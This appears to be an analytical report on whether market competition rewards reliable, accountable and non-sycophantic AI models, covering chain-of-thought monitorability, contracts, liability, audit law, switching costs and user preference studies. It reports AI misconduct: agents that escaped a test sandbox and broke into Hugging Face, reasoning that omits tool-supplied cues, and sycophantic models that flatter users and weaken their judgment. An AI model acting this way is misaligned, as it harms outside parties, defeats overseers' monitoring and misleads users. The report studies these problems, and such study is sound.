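In all 15 models, R was lower, by 0.08 to 0.77, when the clue came through a tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message. R was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably raise R. Business agents get much of their information through tools, so the record may be weakest where companies most need it. The study did not include closed models, and it relied on another model to judge the transcripts. It measured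 whether the reasoning reported a decision, not what caused the answer.

Reasoning may also become harder to read as models improve. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well observers could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and released the model anyway. They conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitoring. Astra was among the steadiest models on the office tasks described earlier, so a customer who chose it for its consistency would have got a model whose reasoning was harder to check. An AI product can therefore be reliable without being easy to hold accountable, although Hannan and Freeman expected selection to favour reliability and accountability together.

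A log of actions is safer evidence, since the software around the model can write it without relying on the model's own account.

### Contracts and procurement

Large customers can demand accountability as a condition of purchase. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for United States federal agencies, has proposed a contract clause for language models that process government data. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the duties would also apply to developers and service providers in the contractor's supply chain that have no contract with the government.

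The GSA published a first draft of its AI contract clause in March 2026 and revised it in June after suppliers objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several protections for contractors, including a trade-secret exemption from the duty to provide documentation. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026), so it could not yet have barred any product from federal purchases. But the episode shows a customer asking for accountability without a court or regulator forcing it to, and suppliers bargaining over the terms.

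Private customers can ask for an indemnity, a promise by the provider to cover certain losses. In 2023, Microsoft (with its Copilot Copyright Commitment) and OpenAI (with its Copyright Shield) promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. These promises are much narrower than answering for everything an agent does. Because the two companies made similar promises within months of each other, the promises gave customers little reason to choose one company over the other.

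After the Hugging Face breach, lawyers began to recommend broader terms in contracts with AI vendors. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* advises companies to revisit these contracts to cover containment, human approval for privileged actions, cooperation after an incident and indemnification. It gives no figures on how many customers obtained such terms or changed vendors to get them.

### Liability and insurance

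Courts can make companies that buy AI systems care about accountability by holding them liable for what those systems do. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

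The ruling applied to Air Canada, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was too small to change many purchases by itself. The tribunal's reasoning still gives companies that deploy agents a motive to keep records and seek an indemnity from the provider, especially if their agents have thousands of such conversations a day and they stand to lose far more than one bereavement fare.

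A company would normally pass some of that risk to an insurer. Since January 2026, however, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies, which cover claims by people outside the company. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, wrote the exclusions, which apply to any trained model that can create content (Big I, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). An attorney told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use them. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers sometimes explicitly cover AI but more often exclude it.

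An exclusion this broad does not favour accountable products, because a company loses the same cover whether its agent keeps excellent records or none. Companies are likely to use less AI, demand more indemnities or carry more of the risk themselves. Insurance would favour accountable products if insurers charged less for agents with protected logs and independent audits. The reports on the exclusions give no evidence that insurers offer such discounts, or that customers have changed products because of the exclusions.

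### Audit law

Illinois requires more outside scrutiny of developers than other states do. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its annual audits start on January 1, 2028. The audit requirement covers developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

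Those sums are small for the largest developers. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source in a Bloomberg story that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that pace, it takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. A failed audit could cost more if it put customers off.

The audits will also cover less than a customer might hope. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, autonomous attacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer with a vague framework may find it easy to comply. A bank cannot use such an audit to find out why its agent rejected an application, because the audit examines the developer's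 conduct, not the bank's records.

The audits have not begun, so they cannot have changed which products customers buy. Even in 2028, they may have only a modest effect on competition among the largest developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* predicts that the law will cover effectively every major developer of advanced models, and if all of them pass, customers will have no new reason to prefer one. The law could still raise the minimum standard. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiation and heavy industry lobbying.

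### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for publicly available models. OpenAI had switched off safety classifiers for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which had not been running, would probably have caught the activity.

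After the breach, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces and $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on July 27 that OpenAI had agreed to neither. OpenAI's spokesperson later said the company had notified affected organizations and published its findings.

If customers punish a provider for this kind of failure, some should have left. There seem to be no public reports of a lost customer or contract. This is weak evidence that customers don't punish such failures, because business contracts are usually private and a customer on an annual contract may not be able to leave for months.

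OpenAI's revenue showed no obvious penalty at first. It rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, and about ten of the third quarter's thirteen weeks came after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Revenue at Anthropic, its closest rival, grew by about 47% to $17 billion. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current pace of sales extended over a year) was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The second quarter's revenue implies an annual pace of only about $27 billion. But the November figure had not changed for two months, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections.

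None of this shows what the breach cost. The figures are unaudited, and the two companies have calculated revenue differently. More importantly, nobody can observe how OpenAI would have grown without the breach. If demand would have raised its revenue by 60%, from $6.7 billion to $10.7 billion, but lost business held it to $10 billion, then the breach cost $700 million in a quarter of record sales. OpenAI also cut prices and released new models during 2026, which could have hidden a loss of that size. The flat autumn is just as ambiguous, because a delayed reaction to the breach would look much like the effect of stronger competition.

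Anthropic's growth does not settle whether the market rewards accountability either. Customers worried about escaping agents might not have considered Anthropic safer, because OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI* cites Sensor Tower figures showing that removals of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% the day after OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified projects. That is about four times the usual number, but could still be a small share of users. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51% the same day. The jump in removals shows that some people will leave a product over its provider's behaviour, though they objected to whom OpenAI worked with, which had little to do with records or responsibility for harm.

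### Do buyers need the law?

This evidence may mean that buyers themselves reward accountability. The GSA wrote its clause as a customer, and a company that may have to explain an agent's decision to its own clients has good reason to want a reliable log. Such demand would barely show in public revenue figures, because customers would act on it by setting contract terms or by not shortlisting products that fall short.

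The other reading is that buyers care about accountability only where law and liability make its absence expensive. This fits the scarcity of tamper-evident records and the release of Astra somewhat better. It also fits the breach, which directly harmed Hugging Face rather than the companies buying OpenAI's models. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and customers have little financial reason to punish a provider for one. California's attorney general has tried to make OpenAI bear this cost by suing it on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he seeks an injunction, the surrender of any profits from misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

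Both readings may be right about different harms. Customers will probably pay for records that protect them in their own disputes, much as they pay for reliability, but they have far less reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect strangers. The second reading is also largely untested, because the strongest legal measures are still proposals, pending claims or duties that start in 2028. A better test would compare businesses that use agents for similar work under different liability rules. If businesses with little legal exposure also paid more for protected logs and a provider that takes responsibility for mistakes, that would be good evidence that buyers value accountability even when the law doesn't force them to.

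## Which behaviours keep users coming back?

Reliability and accountability matter most to companies that are responsible for an AI system's work. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister has no log to inspect and often no right answer to check against, and may decide whether to return based on how the conversation felt. If people prefer conversations that leave them worse off, competition for users could make such conversations more common.

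Most of the research on this problem concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It matters for selection because developers act on users' reactions when they train a model and when they decide whether to release it.

### How ratings shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then has it answer many prompts and scores the results with several reward signals. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

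Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs it on sets of test questions, checks its safety and has experienced staff talk to it. It then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the product.

A simplified example shows how ratings can tip the balance. Suppose training scores each answer as

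S = (1 − w) × M + w × T

where M is the main reward signal, T is the score from users' ratings and w is the weight on those ratings. A frank answer has M = 0.8 and T = 0.5, and a flattering one has M = 0.6 and T = 0.9. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Two changes that each raise w from zero to 0.2 would do no harm separately. Together they raise it to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

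### The April 2025 update

Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

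OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on April 24, 2025, and it reached all users the next day. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The tests it did run looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

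By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the update was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, include a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update's behaviour contradicted those rules.

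OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The episode is good evidence that users' approval can make a model more sycophantic and get it released. It is much weaker evidence about how customers would have responded over time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model fell short of the company's own expectations, and neither of its accounts reports that customers had started to leave.

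### Four outcomes that need not agree

The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version over a short period. A provider may also care about other outcomes, and a behaviour can improve one while damaging another:

- approval of one answer, which a rating or a choice between two answers records;
- time spent, in minutes or messages;
- return after a month, which is a form of retention;
- willingness to pay.

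Suppose a provider tests two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 users each. Users of the flattering version spend 20 minutes a day with it, and 70% of them stay from one month to the next. Users of the frank version spend 15 minutes a day with it, and 85% stay. At the start, the flattering version gets a third more use. After two months, it has 490 users who spend a total of 9,800 minutes a day with it, while the frank version has about 720 users and 10,800 minutes. A provider that compared daily use after two weeks would therefore choose the flattering version, even though the frank one would be ahead at three months.

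These figures are invented, and real users of flattering products might stay longer. The example only shows that a provider can't infer the third outcome from the first two. Most of the published evidence is about the first outcome.

### Agreeable advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to a model that takes their side. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people in the United States recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a version that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got a version that disapproved.

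People who talked to the endorsing version rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also rated themselves 0.61 points, or about 13%, more likely to return to it with similar questions. But they were more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

Two further experiments with 1,605 people gave similar results. Participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behaviour. They trusted the reply less and rated it lower when told that an AI had written it than when they thought a human had, but it still swayed their judgment.

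Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If users mistake agreement for an independent opinion, the sycophancy gives them no reason to leave.

The experiments have two limits as evidence about the market. First, both versions took a side, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism rather than their liking for praise. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. Second, straight after one conversation, participants said they would return, but nobody checked whether they did.

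Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed the first limit by adding a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking a side. They had 500 people talk briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

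Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic version scored well above the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but the two did not differ significantly for practical advice and new perspectives. People seem to have preferred the sycophantic chatbot for its company rather than its advice. Still, 45% chose one of the other two chatbots, which is a large market for a provider whose product challenges users.

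The appeal lasted for the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study, which assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood as the weeks went by, even though it did not remember earlier conversations. Compared with users of the neutral version, they consistently found their chatbot more helpful and felt better afterwards.

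By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. So a product can repeatedly win people's approval while making them less satisfied with another part of their lives, and they may never connect the two.

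Three weeks is long enough to rule out some novelty effects. But the participants came back because the study scheduled their visits, so their attendance doesn't measure how many would have returned by choice.

### How much does style matter?

Agreement is only one of the features users respond to. On LMArena, a public website, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025 to separate the appeal of a model's abilities from that of its style.

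In the basic version of Caoui's model, the probability that a user votes for answer A over answer B is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (1 + exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

where V is the value of each answer to that user and the 1 stands for the option of voting that both are bad. V depends on the answer's length, formatting, readability and tone, and on the model's benchmark scores and other abilities. When the user does pick one of the two, the odds in favour of A are exp(V_A − V_B).

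The table converts some of Caoui's estimates into votes. Each row compares two otherwise alike answers for a user with average tastes and an average prompt, and excludes votes for neither answer.

| Difference between the two answers | Estimated difference in V | Share of votes for the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic tone preferred to neutral | 0.05 | 51% |
| Neutral tone preferred to negative | 0.34 | 58% |
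| Neutral wording preferred to tentative | 0.22 | 55% |
| Model with a benchmark index 10 points higher (out of 100) | 0.34 | 58% |
| Answer longer by one standard deviation | 0.69 | 67% |

A negative answer, such as one that calls the user's plan a terrible idea, loses a model about as many votes as a ten-point drop in benchmark scores. Enthusiasm gains it very few, so on these estimates votes put more pressure on a model to avoid criticism than to add praise. Tentative wording also loses votes, even though a model should admit when it is unsure.

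Users' tastes in tone vary widely. Caoui assumes that they follow a bell curve, and the estimated spread implies that about 45% of users would prefer a neutral tone to an enthusiastic one. The effect of enthusiasm also depends on the task, and on coding prompts it helps little or slightly hurts.

Caoui then estimates how much consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, grew between July 2024 and July 2025 as new models arrived. It rose by 38% if users pick the best model for each prompt, or by 54% if they stick with one company. Changes in style account for 39% of the first gain and 42% of the second, and better abilities account for the rest. Style accounts for 44% to 47% of the gain in practical guidance, but only 29% to 32% in coding.

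The figures for style probably overstate the effect of presentation alone. They include length, but a longer answer may be more popular because it is more complete. LMArena's users are also more technical than most people, and they vote where there are no prices, brand names or obstacles to switching. Their conversations average only 1.3 turns, so the votes measure approval of single answers. Caoui has to assume that people choose products by the same tastes.

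The models moved in the direction the votes favour. Between the two periods, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and answers became about twice as long. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's newer models were more upbeat than their older ones, while Anthropic's hardly changed. Developers cite LMArena rankings in their announcements, so they have a reason to care about the votes, but the trend alone doesn't show that the votes caused it.

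### Staying longer without wanting to

People may spend more time on an app even when they are not enjoying it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. The chatbot answered roughly four in ten of these goodbyes with an emotional appeal. Some appealed to the user's guilt about leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

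In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such appeals increased engagement after goodbye by up to 14 times. Few people write much after saying goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase can amount to only a handful of messages. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement, so some people apparently stayed to object.

The same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it. A provider would keep a farewell message if it judged the message by session length, but might well drop it if it looked at whether users intended to return. As in the experiments on advice, these were stated intentions, so the actual loss of users over a month could be larger or smaller.

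### Who pays for approval?

Most people whose ratings shape a consumer chatbot pay nothing for it. Caoui cites a 2025 Financial Times report that about 5% of ChatGPT's users had a subscription, and a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 a month of value from such models in 2024. Both can be true because the free versions are good enough for most people. A provider therefore can't infer from users' approval whether they would pay, or even from how much they say they would miss the product.

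More time spent can even cost a provider money, because a subscriber on a flat monthly fee who talks for an extra hour uses more computing power and pays the same. The provider gains from the extra time if it keeps a subscriber from cancelling or persuades a free user to subscribe, or if the provider sells advertising. A developer who pays by the token, as on OpenRouter, pays more for longer answers but may resent the higher bill.

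None of the experiments on sycophancy asked people to spend their own money. People would plausibly pay for a chatbot that makes them feel understood, since many already pay for companion apps. But the preference for sycophancy in free conversations does not show whether they would pay more for such a chatbot than for one that gives better advice.

### When flattery puts people off

Users do object to some kinds of sycophancy. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and another user and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings separated into three components:

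- uncritical agreement, or supporting the user's views without questioning them;
- obsequiousness, which includes excessive flattery and eagerness to please;
- excitement, or enthusiasm about the conversation.

People tended to like chatbots that seemed excited and dislike those that seemed obsequious. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Readers may notice flattery more quickly when it is aimed at someone else, so people might mind it less in their own conversations.

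Competition could remove one component of sycophancy and leave another. If users dislike open flattery but fail to notice uncritical agreement, a provider that responds to complaints will reduce the flattery while its chatbot keeps giving bad advice. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm, human-like style did not significantly change how far sycophantic advice swayed people, so a less gushing chatbot could do as much harm. Rehani and colleagues found that people who saw more sycophancy in a chatbot consistently saw more empathy in it. The traits may be correlated, in which case selection for chatbots that seem to care would also favour those that agree too readily.

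Users who publicly discuss ChatGPT's sycophancy disagree about it. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the user discussions it analysed expressed serious concern about the sycophancy, for example that it confirmed harmful thoughts or poor decisions. Another 10% were positive about it or related behaviour, and some of those users valued it as a kind of therapy. Only 1.3% reported that they no longer knew which answers to believe. People who write about a chatbot are not typical users, and those who complain may still use it.

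Sycophancy is less likely to help a product win in professional work. A programmer who is told that faulty code is good soon finds that it doesn't run, and Caoui's estimates for coding and mathematics give more weight to ability and less to style. A company that buys an agent to process insurance claims has little use for one that agrees with every claimant. Anthropic's models barely became more upbeat between 2024 and 2025, yet the company's revenue overtook OpenAI's by the third quarter of 2026. Many things besides tone contributed to that growth, but it shows that a developer can do very well without following the trend towards a more upbeat tone.

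Developers can also select against sycophancy themselves, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the April update and promised new tests. Rehani and colleagues used three widely used language models to apply their scale automatically, and the scores separated highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones on all three components. A developer could therefore run such a check before each release with little effort. OpenAI's account includes no figures on whether its later models became less sycophantic. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but those models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family and are too old to represent what is on sale now.

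Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem of sycophancy, since a developer that makes its model less agreeable loses some user approval to rivals. Their experiments support the claim about approval, but the loss of users or revenue remains a conjecture. Developers' choice of default may also matter less if users can change it. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the model is, which suits the wide variation in tastes that Caoui found, but these settings don't necessarily control how often the model agrees with the user. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that about half of users might choose a sycophantic version if providers offered that choice as well.

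## How easily do customers replace one model with another?

Customers' preferences affect which models survive only if customers act on them. A company that finds a cheaper or more reliable model may keep its old one anyway, because switching would take its engineers a month. The harder it is to switch, the longer a model can stay in use after better ones appear.

### Turnover among the leaders

In December 2025, the ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually held first place for only a few months.

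The leading companies changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, and Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with its coding model Grok Code Fast 1. The lead on benchmarks also began to change faster. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score for roughly a year, but from about April 2024 the lead passed between companies more often and by smaller margins.

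Customers also adopt new models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined OpenRouter traffic around three launches in early 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each time, use of the new model jumped at launch and levelled off within a few weeks.

The launches differed in where the new traffic came from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious drop in the use of rivals such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models. The two Google models grew without an obvious drop in the use of any model that Fradkin compared them with, so they seem to have attracted mostly new use. Demirer and colleagues found that newer Sonnet models kept replacing older ones over a longer period, with the most popular programming model changing from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release. Much of the turnover is therefore upgrading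 within one model line, so the developer keeps its customers when they leave an older version.

A model's share can fall even if none of its customers leave. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to more than 250 billion in April. A model that began with 20% of that traffic and kept all its customers, each using it as much as before, would have ended with about 4%. New models could have won most of the new customers and projects while existing customers kept using the same models.

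OpenRouter also attracts people who want to switch, since trying another model there takes little more than changing a name in the code. Its figures don't cover apps that AI companies run themselves, such as ChatGPT. Large firms with older systems probably replace models more slowly than OpenRouter's mostly young customers do.

### Using several models at once

Switching is easier for a customer who already uses several models. Fradkin found that two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, and two chat apps, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, each sent requests to a mix of models. This doesn't show that individual customers use several models, because each app has many users and its requests could be mixed even if each user stuck to one model.

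Records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure are better evidence because they show the usage of individual firms. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from more than 75% in mid-2023 to just over half in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several still put over 90% of their usage through one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mostly experimenting, and that few relied on different models for different tasks.

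Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A firm that used GPT-4o there and bought Claude elsewhere would have counted as using one model, while a firm moving from one GPT version to the next would have counted as using two during the changeover. The data also end in June 2025.

The Azure figures suggest that most firms have a main model, but they don't show how long a firm keeps it. A firm that sent 95% of its work to one model in March and 95% to a different one in April would look equally concentrated in both months.

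### Do early users stay because they are locked in?

Aubakirova and colleagues tracked cohorts of OpenRouter users who started using a model in the same month. Most cohorts shrank quickly, but two that started around a model's launch lasted longer. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, as were about 40% of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June.

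These figures are approximate. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) uses the same data and gives almost 35% for Gemini after five months and roughly 40% for Claude after four. Even 40% retention is modest by the standards of most business software. Keeping 40% after five months means losing about 17% of the remaining users each month, and at that rate only 11% would be left after a year.

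The measure also defines retention loosely. Anyone who returns in a later month counts as retained, even after a gap and however little they use the model, so a developer who keeps Claude 4 Sonnet as a backup counts as much as one who runs a business on it.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the two cohorts to lock-in. On their account, each new leading model solves some problems that no earlier model could. Companies with those problems adopt it at once and build their systems around it, which makes switching too expensive. People who arrive later have no such problem, so they try the model and leave.

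Self-selection could produce the same curves. Suppose 75% of professionals who already have a task for a model stay for five months, while only 5% of curious visitors do. If professionals make up half of the launch cohort, 40% of the cohort will remain. If they make up a tenth of a later cohort, 12% will remain. The difference comes entirely from the mix of people, since the model is the same and nobody has become more reluctant to switch. Aubakirova's essay comes close to this explanation when it describes later users as more casual experimenters.

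People may also stay because they still like the model best. Entrenchment, as used here, requires that users would prefer an available alternative if switching were free, and a retention curve can't show that. Fradkin notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained in heavy demand even though it cost $3 per million tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%. He suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, a stronger brand or a better fit with particular coding tools. Only the last would clearly make switching harder.

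The lock-in account is also hard to test, because Aubakirova and colleagues infer that a model fitted its users' problems from the users staying. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no long-lasting cohort, which is attributed to their never finding a fit, so the account could explain the result whether users stay or leave. To test it, researchers would need to identify in advance which customers had a problem that only the new model could solve.

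Some of the study's own findings suggest that switching is easy. Several cohorts of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, which suggests that people left, tried other models and came back. New open models from Moonshot AI and MiniMax also gained substantial traffic within a few weeks or months, and Aubakirova and colleagues infer "low switching friction" from this.

Lock-in may well explain why some early users stayed, but self-selection explains the gap between early and late cohorts at least as well and requires fewer assumptions. OpenRouter could test this by tracking the same users across several models. If the launch users of Claude 4 Sonnet also stayed longer than others with every other model they adopted, the difference would lie in the users. If they stayed longer only with Claude, the case for lock-in would be much stronger.

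### Where switching costs come from

Aubakirova lists retraining, engineering work and the risk of lower quality among the switching costs, but doesn't quantify them. The market studies don't measure switching costs directly either. Their size probably depends on what a customer has built around the model.

The software connection is the easiest part to replace. Without a router such as OpenRouter, a company using three providers has to connect to each one separately and track three sets of prices and outages. OpenRouter handles this for a 5.5% fee on the credits customers buy. It can also automatically send requests to a second model when the first is unavailable.

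Even when two models share an interface, a company has to check that the new one can do the job. Changing provider means rewriting prompts and repeating tests, the same work companies try to avoid by pinning a version, and a company with no tests has to write some first. This might take an afternoon for a company that sorts support emails and months for one whose agent approves loans.

Agents add tools, stored instructions and test records, and customers keep some of these in the provider's own products. In June 2026, OpenAI told customers that it would close three such products on November 30, according to *Deprecations*, its list of models and services being withdrawn. One stored reusable prompts, one ran tests, and the third, Agent Builder, was for building agents. OpenAI had already given customers a year's notice that its Assistants API, an older interface for building assistants, would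 end in August 2026.

Customers of these products therefore had to do some of the work of switching providers without actually switching. OpenAI advised them to move their stored prompts into their own code. A company that does so will find it easier to leave OpenAI later, because its prompts are no longer stored in OpenAI's dashboard.

Fine-tuning ties a customer more closely to a model. A customer who has fine-tuned an OpenAI model loses the fine-tuned version when OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs. A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the weights avoids this risk, but it has to run the model itself or find a host.

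For people who use a chatbot directly, memory hinders switching more than code does. A chatbot that has stored details about a user's job, diet and unfinished projects can give answers that a rival can't match at first. Exporting the memory reduces that advantage. If there is no export button, the user can ask the chatbot to list what it remembers and paste the list into another product, though the list may omit details that the first chatbot could have looked up in old conversations.

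A company that has linked its office assistant to email, documents and customer records faces a similar problem, because a new assistant needs the same access. Shared technical standards can make the connections easier to rebuild, but security staff still have to decide whether to trust the new provider with the data.

Staff habits are harder to transfer to a new agent than memory is. People who have worked with one agent for a year know which jobs it handles well and which they should check. They can learn this only if the agent is fairly steady, and the knowledge is of little use with a different agent. A steady agent may therefore be harder to replace than an erratic one of equal average quality, even if its provider did nothing to keep customers. Reliability would then lead to resistance to replacement through what customers learn, rather than through how the supplier organizes itself,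 as in Hannan and Freeman. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### When is it worth switching?

A simple model shows how long a customer should keep a model when moving is costly. Suppose that a company pays S each time it switches to the best model available. Better models then keep appearing, so the monthly loss from staying, in lower quality or higher prices, grows by r each month. After t months that loss has reached rt a month and has added up to rt²/2. If the company switches every t months, its average monthly cost is

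C(t) = S/t + rt/2.

The first term falls as the company waits, because it spreads the cost of moving over more months. The second rises, because the company spends more time with an outdated model. The average is lowest where the slope is zero:

−S/t² + r/2 = 0, so t = √(2S/r).

With a switching cost of $60,000 and a loss that grows by $3,000 a month, the company should switch about every 6.3 months, at an average cost of roughly $19,000 a month. If the switching cost quadruples to $240,000, the interval only doubles, to 12.6 months. A router or a good set of tests that halves the switching cost shortens the interval from 6.3 months to 4.5. The interval also falls to 4.5 months if rivals improve twice as fast.

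Switching at the wrong time is fairly cheap. The company in the first example would pay an average of $24,500 a month if it switched every three months and $23,000 if it switched once a year. A customer that skips a release or two may simply be saving its engineers' time for little loss.

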